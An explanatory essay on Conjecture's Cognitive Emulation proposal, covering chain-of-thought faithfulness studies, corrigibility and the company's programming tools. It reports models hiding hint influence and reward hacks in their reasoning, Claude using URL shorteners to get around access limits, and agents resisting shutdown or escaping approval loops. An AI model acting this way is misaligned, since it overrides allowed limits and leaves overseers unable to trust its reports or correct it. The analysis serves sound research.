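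Leahy argued that science has to pass through language, which is a very narrow channel. He thought of intuition as an enormous number of tiny rules of thumb acting together, and of speech and writing as a painful compression of them. People hold only about seven things in short-term memory, use imprecise words, and need paper for arithmetic with more than a few digits. He concluded that the methods people use to coordinate research must be fairly simple, or people could not use them.

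A language model's text can carry only a small fraction of the information its internal state can hold. As a rough illustration, suppose the state at each token consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about a four-thousandth as much.

Leahy thought science could take other forms. For example, a species whose children inherited all their parents' memories could make leaps of reasoning that it never had to teach. He expected neural networks to learn such "crazy, complex, alien leaps of logic" unless their designers prevented it.

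The argument from human science gives good reason to think people can explain a finished machine in steps a person can follow, but less reason to think a computer could discover something new by taking only such steps. It also doesn't account for useful inventions that nobody could explain for a long time. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't find out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Before then, doctors trusted it because they had seen its effect on patients.

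### Intuition and the gaps in the trace

Greenberg raised a related objection. He suspected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain, and that their work becomes open to inspection only when they defend it to others, usually with an experiment. On this view, the chain of reasoning behind Leahy's computer partly records how people justified their ideas, many of which began as hunches.

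Leahy largely agreed, and said this was why a CoEm would include neural networks. He thought engineers could in principle reproduce human intuition cleanly, but that the research might take 50 years. He said large language models already capture most of the intuition a CoEm would need. He also thought people overrate intuition because they like stories about lone geniuses. In his view, most science and engineering happens on paper, between people and in institutions. He was not fully confident that all this would work.

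His reply changes how far readers can rely on a trace. They can inspect every step that ordinary code carries out, but a language model's steps are only as reliable as tests have shown them to be. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, and five of them are model calls that are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another. All five would be right in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of cases, so even with 95 readable steps, the system would rely on at least one wrong answer about 23% of the time.

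The clerk doesn't have to trust the model's answer if the software can check it. In the railway example, the software could ask the model which train the passenger took, then check whether the passenger's ticket was scanned on that train. If it was, the clerk can rely on the scan, and the model's guess only told the software where to look. This resembles Greenberg's account of science, in which a hunch suggests an idea and an experiment tests it. If there is no scan, the clerk either reads the letter or trusts the model's answer.

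Leahy's own example, producing a program, is harder to make readable because the most difficult part, writing the code, is also the part a language model would most likely do. If the trace records only that the model wrote 300 lines, the user is hardly better off than with GPT-4. Breaking the code into 20 small functions, each with a stated purpose, would make the model's work easier to test, but a user who can't read code would still depend on the tests.

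Leahy's reply is also in tension with his view of neural networks. He expected them to learn alien leaps of logic by default, yet he wanted to use them in place of human intuition. A language model trained on human writing may imitate the results of human intuition very well but fail in different places than people do. Conjecture could limit the harm by keeping each model call small and passing on its answers in readable form. But if the model's mistakes aren't humanlike, people's long experience of human error is a poor guide to them.

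### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Since Leahy's interview, AI companies have developed reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This text looks like an easily obtained substitute for a causal trace because, unlike an explanation written afterwards, it could at least have contributed to the answer.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes this definition in an instruction to models, and warns them against writing something that isn't their true reasoning or leaving out something that mattered to the answer.

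*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt (P) influences the answer (A) through the written reasoning (C), along the path P → C → A. In an unfaithful model, the prompt can also influence the answer directly (P → A). For reasoning to be faithful, the text must determine the answer (sufficiency), contain everything from the prompt that matters to the answer (completeness), and affect the answer when altered (necessity). In a program like the one in the railway example, the software can enforce the path through the text by giving step 6 only the results of steps 1, 4 and 5. A reasoning model always has access to the whole prompt, so the direct path remains available.

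A common way to detect the shortcut is to plant a hint. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning.

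In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, drawn from general examinations and a graduate-level science test, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints about the user's own opinion (53.9%).

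A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because Young also found that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Even so, the best model failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten.

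Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and supply reasoning for each answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses silent corrections, in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps but still reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside those steps.

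Models write some of their reasoning after they have already settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a model's likely answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mostly test memory, the probes could identify the final answer long before a reader of the text could. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions at similar accuracy, and up to 30% on hard science questions that need several steps of reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations in the text mostly occurred in responses where the probes also registered a large change of belief, so these passages were not just for show. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty.

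The most detailed test of single steps comes from Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They took a model's written solution, cut it off at a given point, and let the model continue 50 times. The share of continuations that ended in the original answer is the value of that point, V(s). They then did the same from just after the next step a, which gives Q(s, a). The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is the difference:

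A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This step didn't change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks look similar, so a reader couldn't tell from the text that only the second mattered.

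A share near one half, estimated from 50 continuations, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so Du and colleagues pooled neighbouring points and counted a step as consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. In a small model, Qwen3-1.7B with its extended thinking switched off, only about 2% of steps met this standard. Other language models then tried to pick out those steps from the text, but even the best scored only a ninth of what the measurement noise would have allowed. Training them for the task helped considerably with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones.

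The same team also gave Qwen3-1.7B, now with extended thinking on, 100 stories whose readers had strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue that the writer was not. The share of answers that agreed with the cue rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the cue had practically determined the answer beforehand.

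As Du and colleagues point out, a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage if the model would reliably write something equivalent whenever it restarted. These figures therefore don't mean that 98% of written reasoning is unnecessary. Every step of the railway trace would score zero on this measure because the software always continues in the same way, even though each step affects the payment. Altering a step and watching the result is a better test for a causal trace. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a strict version, in which researchers change a model's internal state so that the answer should switch to a specific known alternative. They also apply an ordinary text-based test to the same questions for comparison.

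Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

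In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The experiment was small and contributed to no released model, but it shows how easily developers can accidentally make written reasoning less useful as evidence. Google cited it as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. A log kept by ordinary software would not change in this way, because the model doesn't write it.

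Written reasoning is still useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can help people monitor a model even when it doesn't mirror the computation exactly. Du and colleagues mention findings that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But it is still the model's own account, which falls well short of a causal trace. The results therefore largely support Leahy's distrust of GPT-4's explanations, even for text written before the answer. They also apply to a CoEm's own gaps, so asking the language model in step 5 to explain its "yes" would add a paragraph to the trace without making the step readable.

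Two other approaches that Young reviews are closer to what Conjecture had in mind. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that models reason more faithfully when they divide a question into smaller ones and answer those first. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate the question into a program, which ordinary software then ran to get the answer. The program's steps produce the answer, so they are a causal trace of everything after the translation. The translation remains opaque, and Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, where nobody can write a suitable program. Conjecture wanted a general-purpose system, so it would have to overcome that limit.

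### Checking the product instead of the process

A user who can verify a result may not need to know where it came from. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a small program, the proof checker, to confirm that each line follows from the definitions and earlier lines. The checker works the same way whether the proof came from a person, a neural network or a random number generator.

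On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. If all of them worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which a person would need 440 years to read in real time at 2,000 hours a year. Nobody has to read it, because the proof checker has confirmed the outcome. That check made the result more certain than any reasoning trace could have, and OpenAI put no limit on Magic to get it.

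People still have to read the statement that was proved. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Whether this can happen without such a force is a separate question, and the proof checker can't determine which question matters. Most requests have no exact statement to check. A user who wants a program "that does my accounts" would have to define correct accounts and list everything the program must not do, such as sending the figures to a stranger. Leahy's user, who can't write code, couldn't do either.

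Some questions are about how a result was produced. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, so checking it again can't settle the dispute, but a reliable record of where each idea came from might. A checked proof also doesn't show what else the system that produced it can do. Conjecture wanted developers to know the limits of the whole system, not just the quality of one result.

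Inspecting the process also helps in training a system. Young cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution produced better results than feedback on the final answer alone. The two approaches can also support each other, as when the railway software checks a model's guess against a ticket scan. Leahy's argument from human science arguably favours such a mixture. Scientists publish their reasoning, but others also repeat their experiments, and people relied on aspirin for decades because it worked.

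### Whether this is a method

One commenter thought the original proposal expressed a wish but contained no research agenda. The commenter argued that little of the alignment problem would remain if people knew how to follow an instruction like "make it humanlike and not Magical". Another guessed that researchers would use interpretability to explain language models piece by piece until little Magic remained, but noted that one such result, which they had studied closely, applied only to tiny, simplified networks.

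Orpheus16 and NicholasKees made the criticism specific by asking Conjecture which building blocks it would use, which past projects had produced systems that were both powerful and understandable, and what an experiment in this agenda would look like. They also asked whether it planned to use cognitive architectures, which are designs that divide a mind into modules such as memory and planning, and if so, why it expected the result to be humanlike. Another commenter warned that having many components doesn't by itself make a system interpretable, and that interpretability has to be demonstrated for each design.

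This is a fair criticism of the February 2023 text. A developer could use Conjecture's rules to recognise a good system but would learn very little from them about how to build one. Conjecture's secrecy may account for some of the gaps, but readers could not credit the company with methods they had not seen. Leahy's interview four months later made the goal much clearer, because a developer can test whether a trace is causal by changing a step and running the system again. He was still describing what he called a "hypothetical" system, and Conjecture showed how someone might write one only later, through its programming tools.

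## What the human user supplies, and what safety follows

A causal trace lets a user check an answer but doesn't determine what anyone does with it. When Greenberg asked how readable reasoning would lead to safety, Leahy told Clearer Thinking that it would produce a bounded system, not an aligned one. Safety also depended on a division of labour in which the software reasons, while a person supplies the goal and decides whether to act on the result.

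### A reasoner without wishes

Leahy pictured a CoEm system as an idealised human reasoner with no emotions or personality, which applies the general methods of science to whatever question it receives. "A CoEm system is not an agent, it's not a person," he said. A person has to "inject the volition and the agency" by wanting something and using the system to get it.

Suppose an engineer at a water company asks a CoEm which of 400 old pipes to replace first. The system ranks the pipes and shows its evidence. If the engineer postpones the work because the money has run out, nothing in the system gives it a reason to object. An agent whose goal is to prevent leaks has a reason to resist the delay, just as the coffee-fetching robot has a reason to protect its off switch. The agent might exaggerate the risks or order the new pipes itself.

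Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* plans to factor out emotions, values and desires. Leahy's interview with Greenberg gives a reason to doubt that this would be harmless, though Leahy was making a different point. Greenberg had asked why an AI told to make money would go to extremes, when hardly anyone would end all life on earth to get richer. Leahy answered that most people don't optimise very hard. A friend of his compares them to wind-up toys, which run for a certain number of steps and then stop.

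Leahy attributed this partly to laziness and tiredness, which helped our ancestors save energy but which nobody has a reason to build into an AI. The exceptions include speedrunners, who work obsessively to finish a video game as fast as possible. Leahy expected AI systems to be more like speedrunners than like lazy humans.

If Leahy is right, engineers who leave out emotions also remove one of the checks on human ambition. Conjecture could reply that a system with no lasting goal doesn't need this check, because it stops once it has answered the question. This reply is reasonable as long as a person actually sets each goal.

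One commenter on the proposal hoped that CoEms would keep something close to human values, and thought that even a large group of fast copies that wanted to escape would then probably not want to wipe out humanity. Another replied that the proposal relied on people's ability to contain a humanlike mind, not on the mind's values. Conjecture's plan to leave values out supports this second reading, and it also means that a CoEm can't be counted on to be merciful.

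### Giving the system a new task

Conjecture described humans as "sorta, kinda, sometimes, corrigible-ish". A corrigible system lets people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. As evidence, Conjecture noted that employers can pay workers to do many kinds of task, scientists can design experiments, and speedrunners put huge effort into lowering a fairly arbitrary number. It expected this ability to take on different goals to come "rather naturally" with humanlike thinking.

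Orpheus16, NicholasKees and their co-author understood "retargetable" in a strong sense. If someone trains a retargetable AI with goal X to have goal Y, it truly adopts Y and doesn't just pretend to until nobody controls it any longer. People are rarely retargetable in this way. A dictator may be able to change a citizen's goals, but this is very hard, and often only the citizen's incentives or strategy change. Retargeting an equal is harder still, and the three asked how anyone would do it to a neighbour who was just as intelligent and powerful.

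This is a serious objection to the strong reading, because a human-level system would be roughly its user's equal. The questioners also considered a much weaker reading, close to a minimal form of corrigibility, and wondered why it would be important. In this sense, a system is retargetable if it takes on a new task when told to, without resisting or continuing with the old one. An accountant can move from payroll to tax returns in this way and still want the same things from life. The neighbour example doesn't count against this reading, since nobody's goals have to change. The property is important because Conjecture wanted to use its systems on many problems, including alignment research.

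Even so, the human examples don't quite show that being humanlike makes a system retargetable. The accountant changes tasks because the firm pays a salary, and the accountant wants what the salary can buy. A system without desires has no use for a salary, so its developers would have to make it follow new instructions in some other way. Ordinary software already does this, as when a calculator computes whatever sum the user enters. Retargetability would therefore come more from being software than from being humanlike, and developers would have to make sure that the neural networks inside the system didn't interfere with it.

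### The loop that breaks the bounds

Leahy warned that a user could undo the division of labour with very little code, by putting a loop around the CoEm, as AutoGPT does with GPT-4, and giving it a large goal. His example was an order to build nanotechnology, which he expected to be fatal.

This could happen without any change to the CoEm itself. Each answer might still come with an accurate trace, but the software could act without anyone reading it. The combined system would also have a lasting goal, which would give it the same reason as the coffee robot to avoid being switched off.

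Leahy expected that breaking the safety guarantees would often make a system stronger, so users would be tempted to do it. If the software takes one second per step and a person takes 30 seconds to read and approve each one, removing the approvals would make the work 31 times as fast, which would tempt a company that was losing to its competitors.

The distinction between a CoEm and an agent is also less clear than Leahy's description suggests. A request such as "find out why this alloy cracks" takes many steps, and the system has to choose some of them itself. The proposal sets no limit on how many steps it may take before a person must make a decision. If a person decides only once, at the start, the system is hard to tell apart from AutoGPT, but requiring a decision at every step would make it a slow assistant.

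An AI model that chooses its own means may bypass restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) discloses that the company's model Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token (a kind of digital pass) or a fee. Claude also used URL shortening services, which replace a web address with a short one that redirects to it, to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

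Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and withheld many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the company has since restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing.

Under Conjecture's division of labour, the system would stop at the restriction and report that the data required a pass or a payment. The user would then decide whether to pay, apply for a pass or do without. Requiring approval for each action would not always be enough. A short link hides its destination, so a user who saw only the link might approve it without realising it got around a limit. The user would also need the trace, to see why the system proposed a short link.

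### From misalignment to misuse

Leahy illustrated how a CoEm differs from an aligned system with the example of a user who orders the system to shoot them in the foot. A CoEm "takes off the whole leg", while an aligned system would refuse and bring flowers instead.

In a footnote to the proposal, Conjecture acknowledged that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster. It described CoEm as a way to get from a world where "everything blows up always" to one where "it is possible to not blow things up". The safety claim therefore depends on developers building a bounded system, users being careful, and nobody removing the limits. Leahy added that users should ask only for things they can understand and control "to a certain degree", and admitted that this was not a very formal definition. If all these conditions were met, Conjecture expected the system to do useful work without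 turning to dangerous behaviour of its own.

If CoEm worked, it would replace the danger of misalignment accidents with the danger of misuse. In a misalignment accident, the system pursues something that nobody wanted, and the people in charge may be unable to stop it. Misuse happens when somebody wants the harm or is careless about it. Societies have long experience with misuse. They license dangerous equipment, train its operators and punish people who abuse it. All these measures depend on a person being responsible, which would again be the case with a working CoEm system.

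The improvement is smaller if one misuse can kill everyone, because punishment then comes too late. Earlier in the interview, Leahy mocked safety proposals that work only if no "crazy people who want to hurt other people" exist. He had met people on Twitter who hoped to use AI to cause as much harm as possible. His own proposal accepts that such people exist, but requires keeping the systems away from them.

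### Secrecy, security and research on alignment

Leahy expected this problem to affect any early system that did what its user asked, whether or not it was a CoEm. He called such systems "proto-aligned". A laboratory might use one safely by following a 200-page manual of things not to do. But if the system leaked or the laboratory released it openly, someone would remove the safety measures, and Leahy expected everyone to die.

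He therefore called for "nation-state level security" and wanted AI researchers to stop publishing, so that nobody could reconstruct a system from their papers. This is a very high standard. Suppose five laboratories each have such a system, and each has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year. If the risks are independent, the probability that all five avoid a leak for ten years is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

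A commenter on the proposal asked why Conjecture wouldn't want to release its methods if they were for controlling powerful AI. A possible answer from Leahy's interview is that anyone who can build the controlled system can also build it without the controls. But secrecy is a problem for an agenda based on understanding, because outsiders couldn't check whether the traces were accurate or the limits real, and would have to trust the company.

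The secrecy was supposed to last only until the systems had helped produce something better. In the proposal, Conjecture hoped the systems would speed up work on epistemology (how people come to know things) and on formal alignment methods that would apply even to superintelligent AI. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that the goal of this research was an aligned system that nobody could misuse, "if that is possible though".

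A CoEm doesn't have to be aligned to do useful research. It can rely on its user for judgement, as long as it stays within its limits and the user is careful. The approach therefore differs from building an aligned AI to align AI, which would be circular, though one commenter couldn't see the difference.

Other commenters doubted that a system kept within those limits could be useful enough, because alignment research might need abilities that already make a system dangerous. One guessed that the gap between a very helpful AGI and a very dangerous one was "probably quite small". The loop makes this worry more serious. A system that can plan alignment experiments for a careful researcher can probably plan other experiments too, and a small program is enough to let it continue without the researcher.

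### Replacing people in human institutions

Conjecture also used its test of swapping people for CoEms to make an argument about institutions. The company thought ordinary laws would fail for AGI because nobody could ensure that it stayed within the limits those laws depend on. If CoEms did stay within those limits, existing institutions should be able to handle them. One commenter liked the idea's simplicity and thought it could become a law forbidding an AGI from doing anything an employer couldn't pay an employee to do.

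According to a footnote in the proposal, however, institutions also assume that people have emotional, cultural and "self-preservational" limits. Employees fear prison, care what colleagues think and sometimes refuse orders they find wrong. A CoEm without such feelings and values could match a person's abilities exactly and still fail the swap test.

Suppose a bank requires two officers to approve every large payment, and each officer independently overlooks one fraudulent request in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred. If the bank replaces both with copies of the same CoEm, they may well make the same mistakes, and the bank could miss as many as one in ten. An officer can also refuse when a director orders a fraudulent payment, whereas a system that "takes off the whole leg" would carry out the order. The bank could keep a human officer for the second approval or write refusals into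 the software, but it would first have to notice that its rule depended on human independence and conscience.

Another commenter pointed out that copying what makes people safe requires knowing what that is, which seemed difficult. A third thought CoEms would be safer than people because they wouldn't form unions and their owners could switch them off. That would make them easier for an owner to control, but it would also remove one way employees restrain a bad employer.

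Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, objected to the claim that people have much experience of building "broadly beneficial and safe" systems out of human beings. Dai thinks people don't know how to do this, and that this is a major reason for the current trouble with AI. Dai argued that nobody seems to know how to build a corporation whose leaders don't behave like film villains, and that even organisations devoted to AI safety raced to increase capabilities and handed them to companies such as Microsoft with few controls.

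A commenter replied that food companies don't knowingly and routinely poison their customers, and that medicine now does more good than harm. Both are improvements on Victorian times, though the commenter wasn't convinced that this helped much. Someone else answered that food companies had started adding sesame, an allergen, to avoid liability for traces of it, and pointed to the long list of drugs withdrawn from sale.

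The withdrawn drugs support both sides. Harmful medicines reached patients, but regulators and companies eventually noticed and removed them. Such institutions learn from their failures, which works when the damage is limited and there is time to correct it. They might therefore handle a truly bounded system fairly well, but they are poorly suited to a single mistake that nobody survives. Wei Dai's objection is strongest against the organisation that owns the CoEm, because the plan requires it to resist the temptation to remove the limits. Leahy, who shared some of this distrust, thought AI companies were racing towards disaster and that stopping them was "exactly what governments are for".

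A longer criticism in the same discussion held that CoEm amounted to building more humanlike minds while leaving economic and political pressures as they were. The critic compared this to adding brainpower to an engine without fixing the engine. The critic was probably Roman Leventov, an independent researcher whose profile lists the same interests in "civilisational intelligence" and Active Inference, a theory of how minds work.

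The critic also considered people a poor model because they are hard to interpret, hard to persuade, easy to manipulate, bad at communicating and poor at ethics. Since greater intelligence does little to fix these weaknesses, the critic wanted designers to aim for something better than human from the start.

One commenter replied that developers would have much more control over a CoEm than anyone has over a person. They could read and edit its connections, wipe its memory, restore an earlier state and test it thousands of times under different conditions. This is a good answer on testing, but developers can read a network's weights without understanding them.

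Another commenter argued that if some people, or groups of people, are trustworthy and clear-headed, then some CoEms could be too. The commenter accepted much of the criticism about institutions, and suggested that safety researchers find out why Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, and what would have persuaded it to release a CoEm instead.

Public consultations depend on people communicating slowly, and in April 2023 another critic suggested that authoritarian governments do too. A protest large enough to overwhelm the police usually has to grow from a small one, which the police can break up while people are still organising. If CoEms could plan and coordinate much faster than people, such governments might become less stable. That could be a good thing, but nobody designed those governments around the speed of human conversation, and few people would have noticed that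 it helps keep them in power.

The same critic expected any AGI to reshape society severely, and thought CoEms might do so less severely than the alternatives. That may be a good reason to prefer CoEms, but it is a much weaker claim than saying they would pass the swap test, which requires institutions to keep working much as before.

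## The programming language and the library of small programs

Conjecture published its first detailed development roadmap, by Leahy and Alfour, in December 2024. The first three of its five phases cover software: a platform for running small AI programs, a language for writing them, and methods for combining many of them into a larger system. The fourth changes the language model itself, and Leahy and Alfour reserved the name CoEm for the fifth.

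### A sheet of paper for an intern

The roadmap starts from an ordinary office task, in which a manager writes instructions on a sheet of paper, hands it to an intern and expects a reasonable result. The instructions might be "Read these letters and put the complaints in one pile." An intern can do this, but a programmer can't write it in conventional code, because nobody has an exact rule for what counts as a complaint. Leahy and Alfour call such instructions cognitive programs, and they think most office work consists of them.

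Language models can now carry out many of these instructions. Leahy and Alfour wanted developers to treat the result as software, writing it in parts, testing it and maintaining it. If the sheet has ten instructions, a developer can turn each one into a small program and try it on a few dozen letters. When the complaints pile comes out wrong, the developer knows which program to fix.

The comparison leaves out what interns do without being told. An intern who finds a suicide note among the letters will tell somebody, even though the instructions don't mention it. A program that only sorts complaints will put the note with the letters that aren't complaints, so its developers have to anticipate such cases.

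### From one line to a web game

Conjecture's researchers had found that servers, databases and logins slowed them down more than a lack of ideas did. The first phase of the roadmap was therefore a platform, Tactics, that takes care of all this. Each program on it is a tactic, and a tactic can be a single line:

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

When the program reaches `$do`, the platform sends the text in quotation marks to a language model and stores the answer under the name `selected_animal`. Later lines can use the answer like any other value. The platform also gives each tactic a REST endpoint, a web address where other software can request the result. A phone app could fetch a random mammal this way without its developer setting up a server.

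Alfour (2024), in *Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics*, goes through a complete example, a browser game called Endless Alchemy. Players start with the words "fire", "water", "earth" and "wind" and combine two words at a time to make new ones, trying to reach "house" in as few steps as possible. When Alfour tested the first version with "earth" and "wind", the model returned "dust". The finished tactic works like this:

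1. If the player is new, it records the four starting words as discovered.
2. It looks up the two words the player wants to combine, and refuses the request if the player hasn't discovered both.
3. It searches the database for an earlier result of the same combination.
4. If there is none, it asks the model for a word whose meaning lies between the two, and stores the answer.
5. It records the new word as discovered and returns it to the game.

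Only the fourth step uses the model. Alfour added the database because model calls are slow and expensive, and because the model might otherwise give two players different words for the same combination. The check in the second step was meant to stop cheating, but it also prevents players from sending the model arbitrary text.

The tactic comes close to what Conjecture had asked for in 2023. `$do` marks the Magic, much as `unsafe` does in Rust, and the code around it is readable to a programmer. A careful reader can find mistakes in Alfour's published listing. If the second word is missing, the error message names the first. The line that should store the model's answer refers to a variable, `output`, that the listing never defines. The database also treats "fire" plus "water" and "water" plus "fire" as different combinations, so the same two words could still produce two results. Readable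 code still needs careful review, since these mistakes appeared in a tutorial of about 40 lines by one of the company's founders.

### A language of its own

In the second phase, Conjecture wanted to develop its own programming language, CTAC (short for Cognitive TACtics), which is partly a conventional language and partly a way of writing prompts. Leahy and Alfour gave three reasons for not writing a library (a package of ready-made functions for a popular language such as Python), as most companies would have done. A library inherits the accumulated complexity of its host language and that language's tools. Some of the commands they wanted are very awkward to add from outside the language, because they need access to the state of the whole program. And they expected AI programming to require new basic commands, which they could try out quickly if they controlled the language.

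Leahy and Alfour also made a larger claim about alignment, which people often regard as an abstract, almost philosophical problem. They argued that programming language design is a practical field that already studies how to express a person's wishes to a computer so that the person gets what they wanted. Their argument holds for part of the problem. A good language makes it easier to say what one means, and some languages reject certain mistakes before the program runs. But the computer still carries out a well-formed wrong instruction exactly as written, whereas an aligned system, by Leahy's own 2023 definition, would do what the user wanted even then. No language design determines what the model does inside `$do`, either.

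CTAC was modeled on Ltac, the command language of Coq, a proof checker like Lean that is now called Rocq. People usually prove theorems in Coq by giving commands, called tactics, rather than writing out every logical step. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler ones, and the proof is finished when no goals are left. Ltac lets users combine tactics into larger ones.

Leahy and Alfour's example was the Ltac command `try`. They say it runs a tactic and, if the tactic fails, restores the proof to its earlier state "and tries again". The last part is wrong. According to the Rocq manual and an older manual page, Coq's *Ltac*, `try` catches the error and leaves the goal unchanged, without a second attempt. Further attempts require other commands, such as `repeat`, which applies a tactic until it fails or stops making a difference, and `+`, which switches to an alternative when a later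 step fails.

This small mistake shows a difference between proof tactics and language models. Rerunning a proof tactic on the same goal is usually pointless because it gives the same result, but a language model's answers vary, so a second attempt may well succeed. Conjecture wanted a command that restores the earlier state and then retries, which suits language models better than `try` itself does. Restoring the state is harder than in Coq, where the state is a list of goals in the computer's memory. A tactic in Conjecture's language may already have sent an email or paid an invoice, and no command in the language can undo that.

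The Rocq manual now discourages people from writing new automation in Ltac, and lists unclear behaviour, fragility and a lack of uniformity "due to organic growth" among the language's defects. Leahy and Alfour had complained of organic growth in mainstream languages. The manual recommends a successor, Ltac2, which is statically typed, meaning that the software checks that each value is of the right kind before a program runs. Rocq's documentation groups Ltac2 in the same family of languages as ML, which the roadmap praises. CTAC did not yet have the advanced type features that Leahy and Alfour admired, but they said they might return to these features.

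They proposed two other possible commands. `reflect` would let the system look at a record of what it has just done and write comments on it. `reify` would turn such a record into a new tactic. For instance, if the system took 30 steps to work out how to get a refund from an airline, `reify` could distil those steps into a program for the next refund. Comments from `reflect` would have the same weaknesses as a model's other written reasoning, though they would at least refer to a record kept by ordinary software.

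The roadmap describes finished tools and hopes side by side, so it helps to separate them.

| Part | In December 2024 | Planned or only suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | An early test version with model calls, web endpoints, a database and player sessions; Alfour called its documentation "a bit iffy" | Further development with feedback from users |
| CTAC | An "early proof of concept" that people could try on the platform | `reflect`, `reify`, tracking of uncertainty, precise control over what the model sees |
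| Debugging tools | Internal tools for tracing prompts and analysing networks, not ready for release | Debuggers that step backwards through a run; constrained AI reviews and tests |
| Large libraries of tactics | No published example | The whole third phase |

### What a check and a second attempt achieve

Restoring the state and trying again can determine whether a long program works at all. Suppose that every step must succeed in a 20-step program like the earlier example, and that errors are independent. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the program succeeds in about 36% of its runs without retries.

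Now add a check after each step that notices 90% of failures, and let the program repeat the step once when the check reports a problem. Assume that the check never rejects a correct result and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. With p for the success rate of one attempt and c for the share of failures that the check catches, the success rate of a step becomes:

s = p + (1 − p) · c · p = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.993

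All 20 steps then succeed in about 86% of runs. The improvement takes little extra work, because a run needs only 20 × 0.045 = 0.9 extra attempts on average, plus the checks. But the improvement depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Variation | One step | All 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 36% |
| Check catches 90% of failures, one retry | 99.3% | 86% |
| The same check, unlimited retries | 99.5% | 90% |
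| Check catches 99% of failures, one retry | 99.7% | 94% |
| Check catches 90%, but the retry succeeds only half the time | 97.3% | 57% |
| Check catches 90%, but also rejects one correct result in ten | 98.8% | 79% |

Unlimited retries add little, because the remaining failures are the ones the check misses. A better check helps more. The most doubtful assumption is that the second attempt is independent of the first. A step that failed because the instruction was ambiguous or a document was missing will probably fail again for the same reason.

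Dividing a task into small steps still helps here, because a step such as "find the invoice number" is much easier to check than a finished tax return. Ordinary code can confirm that the number exists in the accounts. When only another model call can judge the result, developers have to measure what share of failures that call catches rather than assume it is 90%.

### Voyager and its library of skills

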